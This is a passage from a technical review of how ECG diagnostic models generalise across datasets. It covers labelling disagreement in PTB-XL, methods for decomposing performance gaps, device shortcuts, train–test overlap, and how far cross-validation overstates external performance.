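The very low agreement on old infarction is mostly due to missing information. PTB-XL has separate fields for the stage of an infarction, but 3,443 of the 5,729 entries (60%) are "unknown", while 1,045 are old and 186 are acute. The SNOMED CT version marks only 84 recordings as having an old infarction, so any other old infarction that 12SL reports counts as a disagreement, even when both sources show that the patient had one.

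The infarction stages in PTB-XL are also consistent with CardioLoom's 2.5% sensitivity for infarction on that dataset. About 3% of the stage entries are acute or nearly so, and a detector that found only those cases would have had a similar sensitivity. Testing CardioLoom on the acute cases alone would show whether it detected them.

Doctors disagree about whether high voltages on an ECG are enough to diagnose left ventricular hypertrophy. Thickened heart muscle tends to produce high voltages, but young or thin people can have them with a normal heart. PTB-XL has a separate code for voltage criteria, so an annotator can record high voltages without diagnosing hypertrophy. A model trained on labels from a hospital that diagnoses hypertrophy from voltage alone would get false positives on such recordings.

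The labelling rule sometimes has to differ between patients because normal voltages change with age. The frozen PEACE model had an AUROC of only 0.359 for left ventricular hypertrophy in children, which is worse than guessing. It usually ranked children with the diagnosis below those without it. Liu and colleagues had trained the model mainly on adults, and adult criteria can make a healthy child's ECG look abnormal. Children's recordings also differ in other ways, so the labelling rule is probably not the only cause.

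### Disagreement between readers

Even people who follow the same instructions disagree about an ECG. Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, had six physicians label 600 ten-second recordings from intensive-care monitors in Amsterdam, with two physicians reading each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

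Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.60 for sinus rhythm and 0.49 for atrial fibrillation. Agreement on standard 12-lead recordings is probably higher, because most of the Amsterdam recordings had only two or eight leads and many patients had complex heart problems.

Most datasets do not record disagreement between annotators. Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad (2025) point out in *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* that annotators usually reach a consensus or let a senior expert decide. The small Brazilian CODE test set is the only one they know of that systematically keeps several readers' labels for each recording.

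Galanty and colleagues also looked for inconsistent labels in four public datasets. They trained and tested the same ECG model within each dataset, on the assumption that a model can't predict inconsistent labels well. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Atrial fibrillation | Sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing (part of CSN) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Georgia | 0.76 | 0.80 |
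| CPSC2018 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

Galanty and colleagues conclude that the labels in Georgia and CPSC2018 are less consistent. But the score for sinus rhythm in CPSC2018 is probably low because the dataset has a label for normal ECGs and none for sinus rhythm, so a patient with sinus rhythm and a bundle branch block counts as a negative. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that labels are correct either, because a model can learn systematic errors.

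Two versions of the model were tested on the Amsterdam recordings without training on any data from that hospital. The version fine-tuned on Boston's labels had an F1 of 0.52 for atrial fibrillation. It found 97% of the cases, but only 36% of its positive results were correct. The version fine-tuned on PTB-XL and Chapman-Shaoxing had an F1 of 0.81. Better labels may partly explain the higher score, but the two versions may also have differed in their training recordings and in how their thresholds were chosen.

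Clinicians can also disagree with the published labels. In *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification* (2021), two clinicians re-read 100 ECGs that a model had apparently misclassified for left axis deviation, a shift in the heart's electrical direction. Their agreement with the dataset's labels was slightly worse than chance, with kappas of −0.06 and −0.16, so many of the model's apparent errors were probably labelling errors. The sample can't show how common labelling errors are overall, because it contained only recordings on which the model and the label disagreed.

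### Do labels matter more than recordings?

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that chest X-ray models transfer poorly because of shifts in the labels, not in the images. They trained models on each of four large datasets and tested them on the others, for up to 18 findings. They chose the best threshold for each test dataset so badly placed thresholds could not explain disagreements between models.

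The models transferred well for an enlarged heart and for fluid in or around the lungs, but poorly for "infiltration" and, at some sites, pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues reason that if only the images differed, performance should not stay nearly the same for more than half of the findings while varying widely for the rest. They also found models that scored well on the same dataset but disagreed about individual patients. They recommend treating a label as specific to its source, for example as "NIH Pneumonia" instead of pneumonia in general.

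The uneven results are weaker evidence of labelling differences than they seem, because some findings can be more sensitive than others to how the image was taken. An enlarged heart is easy to see on almost any X-ray, while a faint infiltration may disappear with a different machine or exposure. The relabelling results are more convincing. When other readers relabelled some of the NIH images, the F1 between old and new labels was as low as 10% for pneumonia.

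PTB-XL+ provides the controlled test that the X-ray study lacked, and it confirms that labels alone can cause a considerable gap for ECGs. But the Montreal team raised AUROC by about 0.17 on two datasets by cleaning the recordings without changing the labels. Either labels or recordings can be the larger cause, depending on the dataset and the condition.

Cohen and colleagues also advise against fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own data, because it may only learn local biases. This warning seems right for bradycardia on PTB-XL, where a fine-tuned model could raise its score by learning not to label most slow heartbeats, without getting better at recognising them. The advice would be harmful for children's ECGs, because the local labels reflect a real difference in what is normal.

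## How can the causes of a performance gap be told apart?

The clearest evidence comes from changing one thing at a time, such as the report language or the signal filtering, and rerunning the same frozen model. Statistical methods can also divide a gap among its causes without a new experiment, but they need similar recordings in both datasets, and ECG datasets are often easy to tell apart. Nobody seems to have published a full set of such tests for MIMIC-IV-ECG and PTB-XL.

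### Different cases or different labels

A model can lose accuracy on a new dataset because the recordings are harder or because similar recordings have different labels than in the original dataset. Cai and colleagues separate these causes by comparing the model's errors on the kinds of recording common in both datasets.

Let $R_P(x)$ be the expected loss for a recording $x$ in the source data, and $R_Q(x)$ the expected loss for the same recording in the target data. Let $S$ be a shared distribution that gives most weight to recordings common in both. The gap is then the sum of three parts:

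$$\Delta = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first part is large if the shared recordings are harder for the model than the source recordings as a whole. The second part measures how much the relation between recording and label changes. The third part is large if the model does badly on recordings that are rare or absent in the source.

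Here is an example with invented figures, in which recordings differ only in whether the heartbeat is slow:

| Invented figures | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate, source | Error rate, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat | 20% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Other | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The overall error rate rises from 6% on the source dataset to 19% on the target, a gap of 13 percentage points. Cai and colleagues usually make the shared distribution proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies in the two datasets. Slow heartbeats make up 28% of the shared distribution in this example. The error rate on it is 6.4% with the source's labels and 14.8% with the target's, so the changed relation between ECGs and labels accounts for 8.4 of the 13 points. The shift from the source to the shared distribution adds 0.4 points, and the shift from the shared distribution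 to the target adds 4.2.

A large middle part does not show why the relation changed. Annotators may follow different rules, but an unrecorded factor can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues showed this by leaving education out of the data for their employment model. Marylanders have more schooling on average than the West Virginians in the training data, and the method attributed much of the gap to a changed relation. When they added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. With ECGs, the unrecorded factor could be a drug that alters the trace.

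The other two parts can help a developer choose a remedy. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed most of the performance loss to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included too few older people, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

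### When the datasets barely overlap

To estimate the shared distribution, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which dataset each recording comes from. If the datasets are equally large, they weight each source recording in proportion to $\pi$, the classifier's probability that the recording comes from the target, and each target recording in proportion to $1-\pi$. A source recording with $\pi = 0.01$ therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one with $\pi = 0.5$. If the classifier separates the two datasets perfectly, there is no shared group to compare.

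This is a real danger with ECGs. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of several pretrained ECG models group recordings by dataset, using PTB-XL and three other public collections. In a test of conduction disturbances, ECG-JEPA scored 1.00, where 1 means that a recording's nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. Even the lowest score, ECGFounder's, was 0.71. Leinonen and colleagues also used a classifier to look for systematic differences between ECG sources.

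Cai and colleagues' formula allows the datasets to be compared on a few properties, such as age, sex and heart rate, instead of the full recording, which makes them much more likely to overlap. But the middle part would then also include the effects of everything left out of the comparison, such as filtering and other diseases, so it could no longer be attributed specifically to labelling.

Making the datasets look alike to the model does not necessarily help either. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image model trained to produce features that hide which dataset an image came from. The part of the gap due to different features shrank, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels grew. The model did no better on the new images than one trained normally.

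### Dividing the gap among several causes

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) divide a performance gap among any number of causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. They estimate what the gap would be if only some of the causes had changed, then average each cause's contribution over all the orders in which the changes could happen.

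Let $C$ be the set of $n$ causes, and $v(A)$ the gap when only the causes in $A$ have changed. The share of cause $d$ is

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A\subseteq C\setminus\{d\}}\binom{n-1}{|A|}^{-1}\big[v(A\cup\{d\})-v(A)\big]$$

In the invented example, the performance gap has two causes, the number of slow heartbeats and the way they are labelled. Changing only the number raises the error rate from 6% to 7%, changing only the labelling raises it to 12%, and changing both raises it to 19%. The extra slow heartbeats therefore add 1 percentage point if that change is made first and 7 if it is made second, for an average of 4. The labelling change adds 6 points if made first and 12 if made second, for an average of 9. The two averages add up to the full gap of 13 points.

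The order matters because the causes interact. Additional slow heartbeats have little effect on performance until annotators stop coding them. Cai and colleagues' formula attributed 8.4 points of the gap to labelling instead of 9 because it measures the effect on a different mixture of recordings, so neither figure is uniquely correct.

The method requires a diagram of which variables influence which, and data on every relevant variable. Suppose atrial fibrillation is more common in the target dataset. The method can attribute the effect on performance to disease frequency if the diagram shows the disease affecting the recording, but it attributes the same effect to the recordings if the diagram shows only the recording determining the label. The data alone usually can't show which diagram is right. Like the first formula, this method also needs a loss for each recording, so neither can directly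 divide a gap in AUROC among its causes.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained it at hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data so that age should be one of the causes. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of that to age. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages are fairly close, although retraining may have helped in other ways too.

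They also applied the method to tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, where it attributed most of the lost accuracy to the images and little to the labels. Cohen and colleagues concluded the opposite about chest X-rays.

Later methods need less prior knowledge or give more detail. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, ask the user only to sort variables into two groups, such as demographics and diagnosis codes, instead of drawing a full diagram. They also calculate confidence intervals, which matter when the target dataset has few labelled cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for drops in performance that an average can hide. If a model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, it may work as well as before for most patients but much worse for one group. The method tests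 whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any reasonably large group, and then which variables could explain the drop.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in data processing by reproducing each change on older data with known labels. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the benefit of repairing the fault.

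Testers can estimate the effect of a suspected fault in ECG data by reproducing it in recordings that don't have it. For example, if they suspect that a Boston-trained model received PTB-XL's aVL and aVF leads in the wrong order, they can swap those leads in held-out Boston recordings. The drop in score estimates how much the mistake lowers the model's score, without using PTB-XL's labels.

### Changing one thing in a frozen test

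The most direct experiment keeps the model and the set of recordings fixed, changes one property of the data, and compares the two scores. Different suspected causes call for different changes:

| Change | If the gap shrinks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the reports into English | Language was probably a cause | Language matters little, or the translation lost some meaning |
| Rewrite the translations as short Boston-style statements | Report style was probably a cause | Style matters little, or the rewriting removed findings |
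| Have cardiologists re-read a sample from both datasets under one rule | Labelling was a cause | The model probably makes more real mistakes on the new recordings |
| Match age, sex and disease frequency | The mix of patients was a cause | Something else differs, perhaps how severe the cases are |
| Give both datasets the same sampling rate and filtering | Signal processing was a cause | The difference lies elsewhere, or filtering can't undo it |

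The Montreal team's cleaning of outside recordings and the relabelling in PTB-XL+ are both experiments of this kind, and both found large effects.

The first two changes are useful only if the test involves text. If translating the reports changes the score of a classifier that uses only the ECG signal, and the labels are unchanged, the testing software has a bug.

As a control, testers should make the same changes to the source data. They could translate Boston's English reports into German and back again. If the score falls, translation alone can lower it, and a similar loss on PTB-XL would not be surprising. They could also resample Boston's recordings to 400 Hz and back to 500 Hz, which removes frequencies above 200 Hz. If that doesn't affect the score, PTB-XL's lower original sampling rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

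Re-reading takes the most work of these changes, and the choice of recordings matters. The cardiologists should not know which dataset a recording comes from or what the model predicted. A sample of only the model's apparent errors would exaggerate how common labelling mistakes are, but a random sample of 400 recordings would contain only about 12 cases of a condition found in 3% of them. A good compromise is to include extra recordings that the model or the annotators marked as having the condition, and then weight the results to represent the whole dataset.

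Matching on disease frequency can also go wrong because it depends on the labels. If PTB-XL's annotators coded only the more obvious cases of bradycardia, matching the number of labelled cases would leave PTB-XL's cases more severe than Boston's.

To measure how sensitive an existing model is to filtering, researchers have to filter only the test recordings, without retraining the model. *ECG-XPLAIM*, which uses recordings from Boston and PTB-XL, describes an extra experiment with a 0.5–40 Hz band-pass filter and a 50 Hz notch filter. The researchers applied the filters before both training and testing. This is a sensible way to choose preprocessing for a new model, but it doesn't measure the original model's sensitivity because training on filtered recordings produces a different model.

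*Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction* describes a clean way to isolate the effect of a device. The researchers used an ECG simulator to convert 194 recordings from General Electric machines, about half of them showing a heart attack with ST elevation, into the output format of a small portable device. They then ran the same model on both versions. Because the heartbeats and diagnoses are identical, any difference in the model's output must come from the conversion or the device format. The method doesn't reproduce some problems that occur in an ambulance, such as misplaced electrodes or a moving patient.

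### A four-cell test for a generator

Testing a generator such as *ECGTwin* requires a more complex experiment because both the generator and the scoring model use the text, the first as a prompt and the second to calculate the CLIP score. Either model could therefore cause a low score on German reports.

Translating the reports for both models at once would not separate the two explanations. The tester should instead choose the language for each model independently, which gives four combinations. The figures below are invented CLIP scores for four possible situations:

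| Invented situation | Generator German, scorer German | Generator English, scorer German | Generator German, scorer English | Both English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator handles German badly | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Only the scorer handles German badly | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Both handle German badly | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Neither does | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

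In the first three situations, the score is 0.72 with German reports and 0.78 with English ones. A tester who translated everything at once would see the same improvement each time and could not tell which model caused the gap.

Two comparisons show whether the generator or the scoring model causes the gap. The last two columns both use English for scoring and differ only in the generator's prompt. If the score rises from 0.72 to 0.78, the generator follows English better than German. The second and last columns use the same generated ECGs and differ only in the text given to the scoring model. If the score rises from the second column to the last, the scoring model handles German badly.

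Comparing the first two columns is less reliable. When both models handle German badly, switching the generator to English improves the ECGs, but the score stays at 0.72 because the scoring model can't measure how well the ECGs match the text.

If all four scores are equally low, language is probably not the cause. The problem could be report style or unfamiliar recordings, for example. To test style as well, the tester could add a third version of each report, translated and rewritten in Boston's wording. This would make nine combinations.

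For ECGTwin, the tester would need to control several details:

1. Use only recordings with German reports, and leave out the English diagnostic phrases that ECGTwin's developers added.
2. Keep the reference recording, heart rate, age and sex the same in both languages.
3. Omit the text describing the reference recording, which would be a third place for German to enter. The developers sometimes hid this text during training so that the model could work without it.
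4. Start each pair of generated ECGs from the same random noise, so that chance differences do not hide the effect of the text.

The tester should also check the scoring model separately, without a generator, by scoring real PTB-XL recordings against their German reports and the English translations. Each recording should also be scored against a report from another patient with a different diagnosis. Suppose the German scores are 0.74 for the right report and 0.62 for a wrong one, and the English scores are 0.80 and 0.68 (again invented). The German scores are lower, but the difference between right and wrong reports is 0.12 in both languages. In that case, the scoring model distinguishes right reports from wrong ones equally well in both languages, and the lower CLIP score in German does not indicate a worse match.

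Finally, cardiologists or a classifier that takes only the signal can check the generated ECGs for the requested finding without using the text. If German prompts for atrial fibrillation produce it as often as English prompts do, the generator is responding to the German text for that diagnosis, regardless of its CLIP score.

### Traces of the hospital and the device

Several studies have looked for differences between ECG sources that are unrelated to the reports. Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues (2023), in *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, compared PTB-XL, a Chinese dataset and one from Georgia in the United States. They matched the patients by age and sex as well as they could, and divided each recording by its largest absolute value to remove differences in voltage scale. A clustering method still partly separated the recordings by dataset.

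Classifiers trained on each dataset were tested on the other two. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell by 0.04 for atrial fibrillation and first-degree AV block, by about 0.05 for recognising patients over 50, and by 0.08 for recognising a patient's sex.

The results for age and sex are the most informative, because no annotator had to interpret the ECG to supply those labels. Different diagnostic rules can therefore explain little of those losses, which must come mainly from differences in the recordings or the patients, such as signal filtering or illnesses that the matching did not cover. For diagnoses, differences in labelling can also contribute.

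A change of equipment does not always lower a model's performance. According to *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, ECG vendors usually process raw voltages with proprietary filters, yet researchers successfully validated a model built on data from General Electric's MUSE system on data from another system, EPIPHANY. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* used recordings from 14 hospitals and left out each of the two largest in turn during training. Compared with the main test, average AUROC over 15 conditions was 1.38% higher at one of these hospitals and 1.34% lower at the other. Performance may change little at a new hospital when the hospitals have similar equipment and coding practices, as they may have had here.

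A device can also leave a recognisable trace in an ECG that a classifier ignores. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers rely on this trace, using 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from the two most common devices at one site. On one device, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other, so a classifier could use the device as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

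The researchers kept two pretrained ECG models frozen and trained simple classifiers on their embeddings. One classifier learned from the data as they were. For the other, the researchers weighted the training recordings so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the test recordings to reverse the original link between device and diagnosis:

| Pretrained model | Classifier's training data | AUROC, original link | AUROC, reversed link |
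|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Original | 0.943 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Link removed | 0.936 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small | Original | 0.903 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Link removed | 0.884 | 0.831 |

The difference between the two classifiers' losses shows how much the ordinary one relied on the shortcut. This difference was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small, which its developers had pretrained on the Boston data. Yet among recordings with the same diagnosis, a classifier could tell the devices apart better from ECGFounder's embeddings (AUROC 0.96) than from CLEF-Small's (0.90). How easily the device can be identified from a model's embeddings is therefore a poor guide to how much the device affects the diagnosis.

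Staff also used the two machines in different periods and for different patients, so the difference between devices may reflect more than hardware. A classifier that received only age, sex and recording year had an extra loss of 0.061, as large as CLEF-Small's. When Mussabayeva and colleagues restricted the test to the years 1990 to 1999, ECGFounder's extra loss fell from 0.023 to 0.014. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining extra loss comes from the hardware.

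Removing the device signal can also reduce diagnostic performance. With ECGFounder, removing one component of the embedding eliminated 91% of the extra loss and lowered ordinary AUROC by only 0.004. With CLEF-Small, the same procedure lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.039 because the component also carried information about the diagnosis.

### How these tests can mislead

Translation rarely changes only the language. A translator may expand abbreviations, complete sentence fragments or turn "nicht auszuschliessen" (cannot be excluded) into a firmer diagnosis. If the score then rises, the cause could be clearer wording or added information. A cardiologist who knows both languages should compare a sample of originals and translations, especially negations, uncertain diagnoses and past illnesses.

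Because causes interact, testing each change alone can miss changes that help only in combination. For example, improving only the filtering or only the labels may not help while the other is still a problem. Testing every combination of the five changes in the table above would take 32 runs. A smaller plan takes 12: one with no changes, one with all five, five with a single change, and five with one change left out. If a change has no effect alone but the score falls when it is left out of the full set, its effect depends on at least one of the others.

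Opposite effects can also cancel out. If easier recordings raise a model's accuracy on the target dataset by 5 points and different labelling lowers it by 5, the model appears to transfer perfectly. It could still fail at a third hospital with the same labelling and sicker patients. Matching the patients would make a gap appear. Shapley values can also show this, because a cause that improves performance gets a share with the opposite sign to one that reduces it.

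Comparing German and English records within PTB-XL mixes the effect of language with the effects of the recording period and the share of machine-written reports, which also differ between the two groups. A tester can check how serious this problem is by running a signal-only classifier on both groups, since any difference in its scores must come from the recordings, the patients or the labels. Translating the German reports avoids the problem because each recording is tested with both the original and the translated report.

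## What counts as evidence that a model generalises?

The best evidence that an ECG model generalises comes from testing it unchanged at several hospitals that were not involved in developing it, with thresholds fixed beforehand and results reported for each condition. A good score on PTB-XL alone is weaker evidence, because many models were trained on that dataset and researchers have compared models on it for years. Ordinary cross-validation on pooled data cannot replace tests at new hospitals. In a study of five ECG sources, it overstated average AUROC at a new source by 0.04 to 0.11.

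### Overlap with the training data

It is hard to check that the target data played no part in building a large pretrained model, because such models learn in several stages, often from collections that other people compiled. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), which introduces a model for brain recordings, distinguishes corpus overlap, where the training data include the test dataset itself, from domain overlap, where they include a different dataset with similar patients and recording methods. Domain overlap is an ordinary benefit of pretraining. An audit in the same paper found corpus overlap in an older model, which had learned from labelled data in 20 of the 24 folders of a test dataset. Those folders held 87% of the positive test cases.

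*Challenges in the application of ECG foundation models to out-of-domain populations* (Goelz, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ECG-FM, a widely used ECG model, pretrained it on 787,677 Boston recordings and 85,955 from the PhysioNet 2021 collection, then fine-tuned it on PhysioNet's labels. That collection includes PTB-XL, CPSC2018, CSN and the Georgia data. *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the developers split the collection at random, so recordings from PTB-XL's official test fold could end up in the training data. The Boston data and those four datasets therefore cannot serve as external tests of the released model, but the Brazilian CODE test set and the Shandong hospital dataset can.

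Goelz and colleagues ran ECG-FM unchanged on 43 professional athletes, whose ECGs were certainly not in its training data. They conclude that it performed well, with a mean accuracy of 89%. But its mean sensitivity was only 33%, and much of the accuracy came from correctly marking conditions as absent. The results for individual conditions are also very uncertain because there were so few athletes.

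Overlap between pretraining and test data is a reason to discount a good score, but it does not guarantee a good score. ECG-FM was pretrained on data that included Boston recordings, yet it did much worse than the two Montreal models at predicting future atrial fibrillation on the Boston data.

*ECG-Soup* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) has a good design for measuring the effect of overlap between pretraining and test data. The models were pretrained once with PTB-XL's signals and once without them, and both versions were then fine-tuned and tested on PTB-XL. PTB-XL makes up only about 5% of the 400,365 pretraining recordings, so the loss of training data should matter little, and any large difference would come from having seen the test dataset. The models beat other self-supervised models in both settings. Neither result is a frozen test, though, because fine-tuning uses PTB-XL's labels.

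Removing shared patients does not remove all overlap. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training and test data of models that read microscope images of tissue. Overlap in source hospitals was always higher than overlap in individual cases, and it remained even where removing duplicate cases seemed to have worked. ECG datasets can also share a source. Leinonen and colleagues merged PTB-XL with the older and smaller PTB dataset because the two have a common origin, so training on one and testing on the other would be a doubtful external test.

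Testers also need to check whether any component of a system was trained on the test data. ECG-LENS, for instance, includes the classifier MERL, which was almost certainly trained on the Boston data used for the test.

### Repeated use of the same test sets

A model's score on a test set can be inflated even if the set was never used for training, because the developers may have chosen the model's design by looking at scores on that set. *Position* surveyed 28 papers on pretrained ECG models, of which 23 reported results on PTB-XL and 25 used at least one of PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN. If a team trains ten versions of a model and publishes the one that does best on PTB-XL, the published score overestimates how well the model will do on new data, even though the training data included no PTB-XL recordings.

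The same selection happens across a research field. Suppose 23 models all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores varied independently, the best one would be about 0.92 on average. The real effect is smaller because models tested on the same recordings tend to make some of the same errors, but a difference of 0.01 between published models could still be due to chance.

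Rare conditions make the scores noisier. In PTB-XL's standard test fold, 13 labels have fewer than ten cases. For a condition with nine cases, moving one case from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom lowers AUROC by 0.11. *Position* reports that 43% of the papers gave no confidence intervals for their main results, and that following better practices changes which models appear best.

If a model was trained on other data and then frozen, a tester can reduce sampling noise by evaluating it on all of PTB-XL instead of only the test fold, which gives roughly ten times as many cases. Labels outside folds nine and ten are less reliable, because the curators reserved those two folds for patients whose recordings a human had certainly checked. The tester could report results for both the full dataset and the test fold.

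When many teams use the same prepared files, they also share any mistakes in them. Lewis and colleagues found that a benchmark's training and test files had the label columns for three codes in different orders, which distorted the scores.

Many benchmark scores come from models whose final layer was trained on the target dataset, so they need a baseline. Lewis and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of an ECG network with random weights. This baseline reached an average AUROC of 0.836 over 98 labels, compared with 0.936 for their best model. *Position* reports that such a network matched leading pretraining methods on many tasks. An AUROC of 0.84 in this kind of test is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything useful for the new hospital from pretraining.

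### Choices made on the target data

Researchers can easily tune a classifier's thresholds on the test data by accident. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* avoided this by training a classifier on PTB-XL's folds one to eight, choosing its thresholds on fold nine and testing it on fold ten. The researchers then ran the classifier, with the same thresholds, on 15,931 recordings from Ningbo in China, where its average AUROC was 0.889 and its average F1 was 0.559. Choosing new thresholds on the Ningbo data could have raised the F1.

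A zero-shot model's scores depend on the wording of its text descriptions. A tester who writes five sets and reports the one that works best on PTB-XL has used PTB-XL's labels to build the classifier. The tester should choose the wording using source data or settle on it before looking at any target labels.

Preprocessing is less clear-cut. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* scaled all outside recordings with statistics from PTB-XL's training data, so nothing in the preprocessing depended on the new hospital. The Montreal team's cleaning adjusted to the outside recordings, so its test measured the model and the adjustment together.

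The choice of recordings can change a test's result more than any threshold. *I-GraphECG* tested a locked PTB-XL model on the Georgia data, but kept only recordings whose codes all fit exactly one of the model's categories. This removed 75% of the recordings and left 2,586. All the normal ECGs stayed in, but only 12% of those with ST/T changes and 13% of those with conduction disturbances did. The paper calls the remaining recordings "rhythm-clean subsets". The results apply to patients with one simple kind of finding, and a hospital can't identify those patients before someone has read their ECGs.

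### How much does cross-validation overstate performance?

Developers who have no outside dataset often rely on K-fold cross-validation. They divide their data at random into K parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been the test set. They use the average score to estimate future performance. Leave-source-out validation works the same way, except that each part contains all the data from one source, such as a hospital.

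Leinonen and colleagues tested how well both methods predict performance at a new source. They combined 103,438 recordings from five sources: PTB with PTB-XL, Georgia, Shandong, CSN, and CPSC2018 with its supplement. They left out one source at a time, calculated both estimates and trained a final model on the other four, and tested that model on the one left out. The error for source $i$ is $e_i=\hat y_i-y_i$, where $\hat y_i$ is the estimated AUROC and $y_i$ is the actual one. The mean error $\mu$ is the bias, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the errors vary between sources. The total error is $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$.

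The results for AUROC averaged over conditions were:

| Classifier | K-fold: bias | K-fold: SD | K-fold: total error | Leave-source-out: bias | Leave-source-out: SD | Leave-source-out: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
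| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

K-fold estimates were too high for every classifier, even though the training data came from four sources. Random splitting puts recordings from each source in both the training and test sets, so the test set never includes an unfamiliar source.

Leave-source-out validation removed most of the bias. The errors varied more for three of the four classifiers, but the total error was lower for all four. The transformer barely benefited, because its estimates went from too high to too low. Some underestimation is expected with this method, since each trial model is trained on three sources and the final model on four.

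An estimate with a bias near zero can still be far off for a particular hospital. The residual network's total error was 0.137, so a model with an estimated AUROC of 0.85 could easily score 0.75 at the next hospital. Five sources are also too few to measure the bias precisely. For the residual network, the standard error of the bias is about 0.06.

Developers with only one source can't use leave-source-out validation. When Leinonen and colleagues trained the residual network only on PTB and PTB-XL, five-fold cross-validation overstated its AUROC on the other sources by an average of 0.053.

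These figures may not carry over exactly to Boston and PTB-XL, because three of the five sources are Chinese and supply more than 70% of the recordings. The estimate and the actual score may also cover slightly different conditions, since the researchers left out labels that a source lacked. For example, PTB and PTB-XL have no recordings with the general code for right bundle branch block.

### A frozen test for atrial fibrillation

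*Transportability of a Released Deep-Learning Electrocardiogram Model for Atrial Fibrillation*, a package of code and data published on August 27, 2026, is a good example of how to set up an external test. The package is for testing a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on Brazilian recordings, with PTB-XL and CSN as the target datasets. The classifier scores six abnormalities, and the test uses only the atrial fibrillation score.

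The researchers did no training and fixed the threshold at 0.390. The package contains a locked protocol, the software requirements, 44 automated code tests, audits of the labels, and the model's score for every recording. Readers can therefore recalculate the results or try a different threshold without rerunning the model.

The label audits matter most for CSN, because its flutter labels are doubtful. Suppose a classifier finds all 1,780 recordings labelled as fibrillation, but also flags as fibrillation half of the roughly 8,000 labelled as flutter. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its positive predictive value (PPV) would be only about 31%. A reader who didn't know about the doubtful labels would conclude that the classifier had failed on the Chinese data.

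For confidence intervals, the researchers used a patient-level bootstrap:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the dataset.
2. Include all the recordings of each patient drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing recordings rather than patients would treat ten ECGs from one person as ten independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. This would make no difference for CSN, which has one recording per patient, and probably little for PTB-XL, which averages 1.16. The difference could be much larger for the Boston data, which has about five. The researchers also planned a separate analysis of each patient's first ECG.

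The package's public description doesn't report sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, so for now the package is better evidence of how to run such a test than of how well the classifier transfers. The protocol lock would also be more convincing if the researchers had registered the protocol publicly before running the model, because outsiders can't check which came first when the protocol and predictions are published together.

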